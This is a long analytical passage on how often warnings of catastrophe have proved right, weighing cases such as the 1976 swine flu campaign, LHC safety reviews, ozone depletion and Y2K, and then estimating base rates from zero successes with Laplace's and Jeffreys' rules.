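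One of the seven cooling papers shows how little the peer review of a single paper can establish. In 1971 Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider calculated that four times as much dust and haze in the air might trigger an ice age. They wrote only that such an increase "cannot be ruled out as a possibility". Critics soon found flaws, some of which the two men acknowledged, and by 1975 Schneider had helped to show that the paper overestimated the cooling and underestimated the warming from carbon dioxide. That paper alone accounts for 144 of the 325 citations in the cooling column. (Scientists also cite papers in order to correct them, so citations measure attention better than they measure agreement.)

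The other kinds of backing pointed towards warming. In a 1977 poll, 24 eminent climatologists tended to expect slight warming. Two years later, a US National Research Council panel led by the climate modeller Jule Charney estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius. The panel's report did not mention an ice age.

The belief in a consensus came largely from the press. *Newsweek* named four scientists in its 1975 article, but Peterson and colleagues point out that none of them offered a projection. Lowell Ponte's popular 1976 book, *The Cooling*, predicted that cooling could kill billions of people by 2050. Reid Bryson, a climatologist who was himself worried about cooling, wrote the preface and warned readers that there were very few pages he could accept without question. A coder should therefore record the predicted ice age as a claim by journalists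 and a few scientists, with no survey or official assessment supporting it.

### The swine flu campaign of 1976

The 1976 swine flu scare was a false alarm with nearly all the institutional backing a warning can have. In February, the US Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified an unfamiliar influenza virus in recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It resembled the virus of the 1918 pandemic. Roughly 200 recruits caught it, and tests indicated that it had spread from one to another. Richard Krause, who had just become director of the federal institute for infectious diseases, recalls in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* that the disease was reportedly mild apart from one or two deaths.

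On 10 March the government's advisory committee on vaccines concluded that a pandemic was possible and recommended a national vaccination programme. Nobody under fifty had antibodies to the virus, and for once there was time to make a vaccine before the winter. But the manufacturers grew vaccine in hens' eggs, had finished the year's production, and were about to slaughter the roosters needed to fertilise the eggs. One committee member wanted to stockpile the vaccine instead of giving it.

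The CDC took the plan to the health department, and President Gerald Ford announced it at a press conference with Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the two most famous vaccine scientists in the country. Four congressional committees approved it. When the CDC asked state health directors and medical societies for comments, only an official from New Jersey opposed the plan, though Wisconsin's medical society wanted no federal involvement.

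The virus did not spread. By December doctors had vaccinated more than 40 million people and noticed that Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis, seemed unusually common among them. Officials stopped the campaign on 16 December, and the next health secretary dismissed the CDC's director, David Sencer.

Thirty years later Sencer and Donald Millar, who had run the campaign, defended the decision in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They granted that the decision deserved serious debate but argued that when lives are at stake, it is better to do too much than too little. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is reasonable, and it explains why government action is weak evidence that a danger is likely. The campaign had a budget of $137 million. Suppose, for illustration, that a pandemic would have cost $10 billion and that the vaccine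 would have prevented it. Ignoring side effects, the spending was then worthwhile at any probability above 1.4 per cent. A government that acted at that threshold could respond to about seventy false alarms for every real pandemic and still break even.

The backing of the committee, the CDC, the President and Congress should count as something closer to one endorsement than four, because everyone after the committee relied mostly on the same few facts from Fort Dix.

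A base rate that includes institutional warnings has to count this one as a failure, although the committee expressed low certainty. A coder who credits Flammarion for calling mass poisoning "improbable" should also credit the committee for calling a pandemic a possibility.

### When institutions reject a danger

Institutions also examine warnings of doom and reject them. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might set fire to the air. His colleague Hans Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations and said in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute", according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Teller then worked on the problem with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, and their report circulated inside the Los Alamos laboratory in 1946.

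The fear was that the heat of the explosion would make nitrogen nuclei in the air react with one another. If those reactions released energy faster than the hot air radiated it away, the burning would spread through the whole atmosphere. The three physicists compared the two rates, and wherever they lacked measurements, they chose the assumption that made disaster look more likely. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei react about as readily as their size allows. The air still lost energy faster than the reactions released it at every temperature they considered, though only about 1.6 times as fast at the most extreme temperatures. According to the abstract, reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, no bomb then under consideration could produce such temperatures.

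The report was right, but it had serious faults as a safety review. It was dated a year after the first test and the bombing of Hiroshima. One of its three authors had raised the alarm himself, which counts in its favor, but all three worked on the bomb project, and the government kept the report secret until 1973. It also ended with a call for more work, because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support. Some people who watched the first test still had doubts. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog quotes James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, who saw the flash last longer than he expected and thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

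CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, publicly reviewed the safety of its Large Hadron Collider. Some people feared it would create tiny black holes that would swallow the Earth, or "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) replied that cosmic rays with more energy than the collider's collisions have struck the Earth, the Sun and far denser stars for billions of years, and these bodies still exist. They added that any black holes should evaporate almost at once, and that results from an earlier American collider indicated that strangelets were unlikely to form.

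*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of attempts to stop the collider in court, describes all five reviewers as members of CERN's own theory division, although the review itself lists one of them, Igor Tkachev, under a different institution. An earlier review, from 2003, had relied on expecting black holes to evaporate, and the physicist William Unruh then published work that weakened this part of its argument. Steven Giddings of the University of California took on a long study of the remaining danger, and Michelangelo Mangano, one of the five, volunteered to join him.

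By contrast, CERN's scientists never formally answered the papers of another critic, Otto Rössler, a German biochemist who thought the black holes might destroy the Earth. Two major journals rejected the papers. A coder shouldn't treat CERN's silence as a refutation. The study by Giddings and Mangano is much better evidence against Rössler's claim, because it deals with the kind of disaster he feared.

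Even a thorough review can contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used the collider to show how much this matters. When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they give the probability on the condition that their argument is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed).

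According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is one chance in a thousand that the safety argument has a serious flaw, and one in a million that the collider is deadly if it does. The chance that the argument is flawed and the collider is deadly is then one in a billion (10⁻⁹). That is still very small, but it is 10³¹ times larger than the experts' figure, which therefore adds almost nothing to the total.

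Physicists at Los Alamos did make a mistake of this kind. They overlooked a reaction in part of a hydrogen bomb's lithium fuel, and in 1954 the bomb exploded with about two and a half times the force they had predicted. The best protection is to have several arguments that could not all fail for the same reason. If each of two arguments has one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and the flaws are unconnected, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The reasoning applies equally to people who predict disaster, and von Foerster's margin of error is an example.

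Countries have since exploded many hydrogen bombs in the atmosphere, and the collider has run for years. Both rejections have held up, although if either had been wrong, nobody would have survived to record it.

### The flood of 1524

Institutions can also be wrong together when they share a belief that none of them tests. In February 1524 Jupiter and Saturn met again, and all seven planets that astrologers recognised gathered in Pisces, a water sign. Many astrologers, including Johannes Stöffler, took this seriously, and some announced a second great flood. Schoener (2007), in *‘The Flood’ of 1524*, describes how printing turned a scholarly discussion into an event that all of Europe followed and that briefly overshadowed even Martin Luther.

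History Today's *Bad Omens* reports that, in response to the prediction, Romans built up large stores of grain, several German city governments reinforced their walls, and landowners around Vienna sold low-lying fields at a loss. Hundreds of Londoners waited by the Thames on the morning of 1 February.

The flood prediction had good institutional backing by the standards of the time. Universities taught astrology, especially to future physicians, and rulers kept astrologers at court. The prediction had critics, including the philosopher Agostino Nifo, who wrote a book against it several years before the date. But they mostly argued that others had misread the planets, and seldom questioned whether anyone could predict floods from the planets. A survey of the learned literature would therefore have found a lively debate but little doubt about the assumption that was wrong.

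It rained heavily in parts of Italy that year, while other parts of Europe stayed dry. Eamon notes in *Astrology and Prophecy in the Renaissance* that Leonhard Reinmann, a German astrologer, had also predicted a peasant uprising, and the German Peasants' War did begin in 1524. A coder should enter that as a separate claim that came true, but one success among many predictions can easily be luck. Some historians think the failed flood helped to discredit astrology, but any such effect was slow, since Johannes Kepler was still casting horoscopes a hundred years later.

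The astrologers could have checked many earlier conjunctions, but their profession had no habit of doing so. A modern weather service, by contrast, compares its forecasts with the weather every day. Before giving a claim extra weight for its backing, a coder should find out whether the body behind it tests its methods against results, because a body that doesn't can add prestige to a claim without making it more likely to be true.

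### Specialists whom institutions ignored

A rule that keeps only officially supported warnings would also remove some that were right. In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy, a former National Security Council official, call the people who gave such warnings Cassandras, after the princess in Greek myth whose true prophecies nobody believed. In *Cultivating Cassandras*, his summary of the book in The Pennsylvania Gazette, Clarke describes Ivor van Heerden, deputy director of a hurricane research centre at Louisiana State University, whose storm-surge models led him to conclude that the levees of New Orleans could not withstand a very powerful hurricane. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in August 2005. Clarke also cites a Japanese seismologist who warned of the disaster at the Fukushima nuclear plant and a Boston accountant who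 saw that Bernard Madoff's investment fund would collapse.

Clarke and Eddy turned their cases into a checklist, the "Cassandra coefficient". It covers the person giving the warning, the predicted event, the decision-makers and the critics. Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, names six of its 24 factors:

- nothing like the predicted event has happened before
- responsibility is spread among many decision-makers
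- too many other problems compete for their attention
- they lack the expertise to understand the data
- the forecaster has an off-putting personality
- the forecaster, in a hurry to give the warning, has incomplete data or has not followed strict procedures

The checklist produces no score, and Garber notes that Clarke and Eddy want an analyst to use subjective judgement.

Most of these factors explain why people ignore a warning but don't show that it is correct. Nancy Lieder wrongly predicted that a passing planet would tip the Earth over in 2003, and her warning also described something unprecedented that no official was responsible for preventing. Big Think's description of a Cassandra includes a more useful requirement, that the forecaster be an expert with strong data, but to apply it the coder must again assess credentials and method.

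The way Clarke and Eddy found their cases is a bigger problem. Clarke started from the observation that inquiries after disasters often find an expert who saw the disaster coming. Nobody holds an inquiry into a disaster that didn't happen, so the experts who were wrong remain unknown. Suppose that over twenty years 1,000 specialists each warn of a different disaster that their institutions consider unlikely, and thirty of the disasters occur. Inquiries would find thirty ignored experts, and a book about them would contain only successes, even though just 3 per cent of all the ignored experts had been right.

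A commenter on Clarke's article similarly pointed out that if he started a blog for every major city and predicted an economic crash in each, a few of the blogs would turn out to be right. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) credits Clarke and Eddy with above-average skill at choosing warnings, but finds that they never convincingly explained how they did it. Without that explanation, nobody else can use their method to build a reference class.

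Another of their examples shows that a person can have one kind of backing and lack another. The climate scientist James Hansen told Congress in 1988 that people were changing the climate, and Clarke presents him as an expert whom the authorities tried to silence. But Charney's panel had already published its estimate of future warming in 1979, and its foreword warned that waiting to see might mean waiting too long. Hansen went further by arguing that the change had begun, but his view of the physics was close to that of an official assessment. He lacked support from the White House. A filter that required an assessment would probably keep his warning, while one that required government action would remove it.

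Hansen later argued that the sea could rise much faster than the UN's climate panel expects, perhaps by several metres in as little as fifty years. He has less backing for that claim than he had in 1988, and a coder should not count the earlier support towards it. As with credentials, backing should count only if the claim had it when it was made.

Clarke and Eddy also applied their checklist to dangers that had not yet arrived, which is a fairer test. They chose pandemics, rising seas, nuclear winter, asteroids, artificial intelligence, gene editing and the spread of internet-connected devices. A pandemic came within three years, but public health agencies had been warning of one for decades, so its arrival is weak evidence that the checklist can identify experts whom institutions have wrongly ignored. The outcomes of the other six are not yet known.

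## Adding the scientific warnings that came true

Clarke and Eddy collected experts who had been right, while the encyclopedia's editors collected predicted dates that passed without incident. Both chose their cases by outcome, so neither collection can show how often warnings come true.

Suppose a share p of all warnings are true, and a compiler includes each true warning with probability a and each false one with probability b. The share of true warnings on the finished list is

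pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

In an invented example, 40 per cent of warnings are true. Someone looking for failures picks up half of the false warnings and, by mistake, one in twenty of the true ones, so their list is about 6 per cent true. Someone looking for neglected experts picks up half of the true warnings and one in twenty of the false ones, so their list is about 87 per cent true. Nobody can recover the real 40 per cent from either list without knowing the selection rates, a and b, and compilers rarely record what they left out.

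A sample of warnings is usable only if researchers choose them by a rule that ignores how they turned out. For example, a researcher could take every health warning on a newspaper's front page in one year, wait thirty years, and score each as true, false, averted or undecided. "Averted" means that the danger was real and people removed it. "Undecided" covers warnings whose date has not come or whose evidence is still poor. If T of N warnings were true, A were averted and U are undecided, the share that were right lies between (T + A)/N and (T + A + U)/N. Publishing both figures stops the researcher from hiding awkward cases among the undecided.

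### Thirty-one public alarms

The closest thing to such a sample is a small set of 31 health warnings from 1948 to 1971. They come from Edward Lawless's 1977 book about technologies that had become public controversies, and the sociologist Allan Mazur later re-examined them. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book about them, reports that 18 proved valid and 13 did not. That is 58 per cent valid, compared with zero in the popular lists.

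Mazur also looked for signs that could have separated the two groups at the time. Warnings that reached the press through ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. Warnings were also true more often when they appeared on their own than when the news was already full of other health scares. The amount of publicity made no difference.

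This is some of the best evidence that the source of a warning matters, but it comes from only 31 cases, and Mazur found the pattern in the same cases he had just scored, so it needs testing on others. The pesticide DDT did great damage to birds, yet both signs would have counted against Rachel Carson's warning about it. She wrote as a journalist and citizen, and *Silent Spring* appeared soon after alarms over cranberries and the drug thalidomide.

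Lawless also chose cases that had caused a stir, so his book was unlikely to include warnings that everyone accepted at once or that everyone ignored.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

A larger study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), gathered 88 cases in which critics had accused governments of regulating a danger that did not exist. (This is Steffen Foss Hansen, not the James Hansen in the argument about climate models.) Two of the three researchers returned to the cases in a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency. The agency had already asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received none that it thought suitable.

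In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if it passed two tests. A regulator must have acted against a suspected risk, for instance with a ban or a warning label, and later evidence must have shown, with at least 67 per cent confidence, that the activity did not pose that risk. They looked first for reviews by international bodies, then for national reviews, and then for journal papers. The chapter's full list divides as follows.

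| Category | Cases | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence of a hazard and of exposure to it | Acid rain |
| Jury still out | 32 | Uncertain or disputed evidence | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | Nobody took regulatory action | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Risk defined too narrowly | 7 | Critics dismissed one harm and overlooked others | Nuclear power |
| Risk trade-off | 6 | Removing one danger could create another | Nitrites in bacon |
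| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Passed both tests | Saccharin |

The four genuine false alarms were saccharin, the swine flu campaign of 1976, the slow approval of irradiated food, and a 1971 decision by the US Department of Agriculture to have farmers plant extra maize. The department expected a fungal disease to ruin the harvest for a second year. The disease returned but did much less damage, probably because the weather had changed. Saccharin had caused bladder cancer in rats, but most scientists now think the process responsible does not operate in humans. Hansen and Tickner argue that officials could not have known this when they required a warning label.

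The result is a serious problem for anyone who relies on lists of debunked scares. Twenty-eight of the 88 cases came at least partly from *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, a booklet from the American advocacy group ACSH. Hansen and Tickner judged only two of those 28 to be false alarms and classed six as real risks.

Even so, later writers have overstated the finding. Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, state that all but four of the cases were real risks or still undecided. That leaves out the 24 cases in the other three categories, some of which were plainly mistaken as warnings. For example, large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so the case is not a regulatory false alarm, but it should count as a failure in any estimate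 of how often warnings are right.

### Whether the real risks were real

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox thought the researchers had called risks real too readily. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that they treated regulators' cautious upper limits as the true level of danger, and statistical associations as causes. They took an assumption about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence that fears of dioxin were justified. In one case, they counted a risk as real simply because a company had contaminated its own product. By such standards, Cox argued, a danger that does not exist can be counted as real, which would explain why the researchers found so few false alarms.

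At least one entry supports his point. The list includes homocysteine, an amino acid in the blood, as a real cause of hardened arteries. Large trials have found that lowering it with B vitamins does not prevent heart attacks, so it was probably only a marker of the disease.

Hansen's team replied in the same issue of the journal. The 2013 chapter concedes that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but it defends the approach as transparent enough for others to repeat and keeps the main conclusion that genuine false alarms are rare.

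False alarms are rare partly because the definition requires strong evidence that something is harmless, and such evidence is hard to get. The chapter notes that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". Cases without strong evidence either way are classed as undecided, and they form the largest group. Some of those cases no longer belong there. For example, a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found in 2024 that mobile phones were not linked to brain cancer. The cranberry scare of 1959 is also classed as undecided, although Resources calls it a false alarm.

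If the 88 cases are scored as warnings instead of regulations, 28 were right, setting aside Cox's objection, and at least five were wrong (the four false alarms and the vaccine). If the other 55 are treated as undecided, the share that were right could be anywhere from 32 to 94 per cent, which is too wide a range to give more than minimal guidance.

Even a narrow range would not give a success rate for warnings in general, because critics chose these cases believing the warnings had failed. Nobody would have nominated smoking or thalidomide, so true warnings are probably under-represented, but so are the foolish ones that everybody forgot. Hansen and Tickner also claim that false alarms are few compared with neglected dangers. Their evidence for neglected dangers comes from case studies chosen because the danger had been real, so the two numbers cannot be compared.

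### The ozone layer

The critics' list also includes ozone depletion, which Hansen and Tickner classed as a real risk. It is the clearest example of an averted danger.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a prediction about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy ozone in a cycle:

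Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is unchanged at the end of the reactions and starts them again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, so losing ozone would expose people to more ultraviolet light.

A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual ozone loss at about 16 per cent in 1979, and its successor lowered the estimate to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984. In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted this. Researchers soon worked out that ice clouds in the very cold Antarctic stratosphere turn chlorine into forms that attack ozone much faster. In 1987, measurements from aircraft flown into the ozone hole showed that ozone was low where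 chlorine monoxide (ClO) was high.

On 16 September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which phased out CFCs and similar chemicals. The UN's World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and Environment Programme sponsor an official assessment of ozone depletion every four years. The 2022 edition forecast that ozone would return to 1980 levels by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The newest edition's executive summary is out and the full report is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's web page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

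The size of the hole is a poor test of whether the treaty worked, because it depends heavily on the weather. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole among the weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade because unusually strong winds around the pole kept the cold air in place, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). A coder who judged the treaty by a single year's hole would therefore call it a success in 2025 and a failure in 2026.

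The amount of chlorine is a better guide. Infobae's *La NASA monitoreó el agujero de la capa de ozono* (2026) reports that chlorine from these chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if chlorine had still been at its peak level from the year 2000.

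There is good evidence that the damage would have grown if nobody had acted. Scientists had measured the cause, much of the damage had already happened, and the cause weakened after people acted. In 2009 a team led by Newman simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3 per cent a year, and that world lost about two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. The conclusion that the danger was real doesn't require the exact figure, which depends on the model and the assumed growth rate.

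### The year-2000 bug

The year-2000 bug is harder to score. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so many programs would mistake 2000 for 1900. Estimates of worldwide spending on finding and repairing these programs run to around $300 billion, about a third of it in the United States. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. People who had done the repairs said the work had prevented failures, while critics said the money had been wasted.

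Italy, South Korea and Russia spent much less on Y2K repairs than the United States or Britain, and they also had few serious failures. The comparison is a rough test, but the economist John Quiggin used it, along with the experience of schools and small firms that had made few preparations, to argue that most of the repairs were unnecessary. It would have been cheaper to fix the most important systems and repair the rest only if they failed.

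The comparison is imperfect because countries that started late could buy software that suppliers had already corrected and copy methods that others had paid to develop. Some also relied less on old mainframe computers. These explanations fit Russia better than South Korea, which used computers widely, and they don't apply to American schools.

The Y2K bug itself was real. In the 1990s a Michigan grocer sued his till supplier because the tills crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. From January 2000 a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 were wrongly told they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

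A coder should therefore enter two claims. The first is that unrepaired programs would get dates wrong, which was true, and repairs prevented many of the errors. The second is that power, banking and food supplies would collapse. The evidence that repairs averted this is much weaker, since no country that neglected them came close to such a collapse. If the coder has room for only one row, the result will depend on which claim the person giving the warning made.

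### Petillo's four cases

The same questions apply to the four doom claims that Will Petillo remembered as having wide expert support. He classed three as real but averted. He concluded in *Memetic Judo #1* that most such claims describe "actual threats to human existence", and that people should assume by default that the danger from AI is real too.

Petillo's verdict on the Malthusian crisis was "false", and that holds for its best-known modern version. Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines in that decade killed millions, but far fewer than he predicted. Petillo accepts for his other cases the defence that the disaster was averted. That defence fails here, even if new varieties of wheat and rice did prevent the famines, because Ehrlich said they would come whatever emergency programmes anyone started.

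Petillo was right that people averted serious damage to the ozone layer. But the harms UNEP lists are skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage. Losing two-thirds of the ozone would have been a disaster, and perhaps much worse for farming than anyone has worked out, but the scientists who warned about CFCs did not predict that everyone would die.

He judged that the danger from climate change was probably real and that people had probably averted most of it. The first claim is sound, since the world has warmed much as the models projected. The second is premature, because global emissions have not yet begun a sustained fall, although cheap solar power and other changes have made the most extreme projections look less likely. The official assessments, which are the best record of what the field believes, do not predict human extinction. Climate change therefore belongs in the "true" column for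 serious harm, but it is not a confirmed case of an extinction-level warning.

Nuclear war is the most doubtful of the four. Petillo credits cooperation with preventing it and mentions terrifying near-misses. If some of those ended safely by luck, the danger was real, but nobody averted it as governments averted ozone loss. Most experts never predicted a war by a given date. C. P. Snow, a physicist turned novelist, did declare in 1960 that some of the bombs would go off within ten years at most unless the arms race was restrained, but they did not. The claim that war was likely remains undecided, because a single history in which no nuclear war happened cannot show how probable one was.

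On these verdicts, one warning was false, one was averted, one was true and one is undecided, so two or three of the four were right. Petillo's figure of three out of four is the upper end of that range, and it counts a warning as right if the danger was serious, even if humanity would not have died out.

### Serious harm and extinction

In all the evidence for successful warnings, the harms were likewise far less severe than human extinction. Mazur's cases were about risks to health. Most of the 28 real risks on Hansen's list were chemicals, drugs or local pollution, and the standard for "real" was low. Acid rain qualified because it had harmed some sensitive forests, mainly high-elevation spruce and fir in the eastern United States, although most forests showed no known damage. Clarke and Eddy's successful warnings included ones about a flooded city and a fraudulent investment fund.

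Warnings can identify a danger correctly and still misjudge its size. In the 2025 essay *The Doomers Were Right*, the blogger algon33 reexamined standard examples of foolish panic and found some truth in each. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did make people rely less on memory. The harm was smaller than the prophets had expected, and the benefits were larger. The essay gives little evidence for some of its verdicts, such as the claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read difficult works. It also shows how much the scoring of a warning can depend on values, because one generation may welcome a change that the previous one dreaded.

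*The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor's April 2026 essay in Palladium, is more sceptical but describes a similar pattern. He argues that since the First World War the public has feared one technological apocalypse after another, from bombing and fallout to overpopulation, pollution, warming and now AI. In his account, careful scholars describe what could happen in an extreme case, then popular writers drop the conditions and bring the date closer. After twenty or thirty years people lose interest, though no one has refuted the original argument.

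Landau-Taylor's earliest example contains a warning that partly came true. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, chiefly from the air. Bombers did destroy whole cities in the Second World War, but by Landau-Taylor's estimate the war killed about 7 per cent of Europe's people, mostly with bullets and shells, making it about as deadly as the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century. British planners also overestimated the danger from bombing. In 1937 they expected an air attack to kill 600,000 people in sixty days, but bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the entire war.

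He also lists some successful warnings as failures. He says industrial countries cleaned up their smog and rivers and replaced CFCs, and treats this as evidence that the fear of pollution was misplaced. But he also says most wealthy countries made the clean-up compulsory, so pollution was a moderate danger that was averted, even if the visions of a poisoned planet were wrong.

His argument is weaker when he says that experts have no widely accepted case that nuclear weapons would destroy civilisation. He points out that smoke from burning oil wells in 1991 did not rise as predicted, and that wildfire smoke in 2017 cleared from the stratosphere faster than models had forecast. Those are fair objections to the theory that soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. But climate and food researchers still take the theory seriously, and a simulation published in *Nature Food*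 in 2022 put deaths from famine after a war between the United States and Russia at more than five billion. Nobody has tested the theory at the scale of such a war.

Experts sometimes underestimate a danger. The ozone hole over the Antarctic was far worse than models had predicted, and most forecasters of Covid deaths guessed too low. So no simple discount can turn a warning of extinction into a reliable estimate of lesser harm. Scientists have often been right that a danger exists, but much less reliable about its size. A coder should score those two parts separately, and shouldn't count a success at one level of severity as a success at a higher one.

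Nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of extinction, but people could record an extinction-level danger that they had averted. For example, astronomers might find a very large asteroid on course for Earth and check its path from many observatories, and engineers might then deflect it. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it, but astronomers have not yet found a giant one heading for Earth.

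## Filtering or weighting the list and calculating the base rate

None of the 181 past predictions on the encyclopedia's list came true, so the share of correct predictions is zero however a coder sorts them. This does not prove that the underlying rate is zero, just as three tails in a row do not prove that a coin has no head. A base rate of zero would mean that no such claim could ever be right, whatever the evidence for it. To get a usable number, a coder has to combine the count with a prior, which is an assumption about the rate made before seeing the list.

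### Estimating a rate from a count of zero

The best-known rule comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician. He assumed that before anyone looks at the cases, every rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. After n cases with s successes, the estimate is then (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no successes it is

1 / (n + 2),

as if the coder had added one invented success and one invented failure to the real cases.

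Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, proposed a prior that favours rates close to 0 or 100 per cent. It amounts to adding half a success and half a failure to the data, so n failures and no successes give an estimated rate of 0.5/(n + 1).

A third figure needs no prior. If the true rate is r, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for r gives

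r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true rate were any higher, n failures in a row would occur less than one time in twenty, so this is a rough upper limit on the rate, given the record. The table applies all three formulas to the groups that remain after different filters.

| Who stays on the list | n | Laplace | Jeffreys | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 181 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Everyone, each claimant once | 147 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
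| People with scientific credentials | 16 | 5.6% | 2.9% | 17% |
| The same, judged when they made the claim | 12 | 7.1% | 3.8% | 22% |
| Trained people naming a natural or technical cause | 6 | 12.5% | 7.1% | 39% |
| The same, after checking who said what | 3 | 20% | 12.5% | 63% |
| Claims with support from a journal or governments | 2 | 25% | 17% | 78% |

A critic can apply Laplace's rule to this list and estimate a 1 in 183 chance that the next doom prediction is right, while a defender can use the same list and rule to get 1 in 4.

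### Why filtering raises the estimate

The scientists on the list did no better than the prophets, since every group scored zero. The estimate rises because a smaller group leaves more of the answer to the prior. Laplace's rule is a weighted average of the record and a starting guess of one half:

1/(n + 2) = [n/(n + 2)] × 0 + [2/(n + 2)] × ½.

With 181 cases the starting guess gets about 1 per cent of the weight. With two cases it gets half.

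The six failures by trained people who named a physical cause are weak evidence against such claims. Suppose claims of this kind come true either 10 per cent of the time or 0.5 per cent. The chance of six failures in a row is 53 per cent at the higher rate and 97 per cent at the lower one, so the failures favour the lower rate by nearly two to one. Yet a coder who removes the other 175 rows raises the estimate from 0.5 to 12.5 per cent.

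Counting only extinction-level claims raises the base rate by removing failed predictions. Of the three claims that survive checking, *The Jupiter Effect* predicted a regional disaster, and the computer bug threatened civilisation rather than the species. Only Heinz von Foerster's paper might qualify, and with that one failed prediction, Laplace's rule gives a base rate of 33 per cent. If the coder also excludes the paper because von Foerster was probably joking about the date, no cases remain and the rule gives 50 per cent. That figure reflects the lack of cases and should not be read as humanity's chance of extinction.

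A coder who thinks one half is an absurd starting guess for the end of the world can choose another. Suppose the prior is equivalent to 100 earlier cases with one success among them, so that the estimate after n failures is 1/(n + 100). The full list then gives 0.4 per cent, and the two claims with institutional support give just under 1 per cent. Filtering still moves the estimate back towards the starting guess, which is now 1 per cent.

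Even for the full list, the 0.5 per cent is above zero only because of the prior, since none of the recorded predictions has come true. The mystic Baba Vanga's date of 5078 is still to come, and few people would accept odds of 1 in 183 that she is right. Laplace recognised this problem when he used his rule to calculate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. He added that anyone who understood why it rises should be far more confident than the rule suggests.

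### Giving the prophets less weight

Weighting avoids the sudden jump in the base rate that comes from dropping cases. If the six rows for trained people who gave physical causes count fully and the other 175 rows count for a tenth each, the weights add up to 6 + 17.5 = 23.5 cases. Laplace's rule then gives 1/25.5, or 3.9 per cent.

That number depends almost entirely on the choice of one tenth as the weight. The estimate is 1.0 per cent at a weight of one half and 10.3 per cent at one hundredth. A coder can't use the list to choose between these weights, because both groups failed every time. The case for discounting the prophets has to come from other evidence, such as the Covid forecasts in which people with relevant training did better than the public. That evidence supports some discount but doesn't show how large it should be.

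The scale of the weights matters as well as their ratio. If a coder gives each scientist a weight of 10 and each prophet a weight of 1, the ratio is still ten to one, but the total rises to 235 cases and the estimate falls to 0.4 per cent. The scale would cancel out in a simple weighted average, but here the prior has a fixed size of two cases, so inflating every weight leaves it with little influence. The safest convention is that a weight of 1 means one full, independent case and no claim gets a higher weight.

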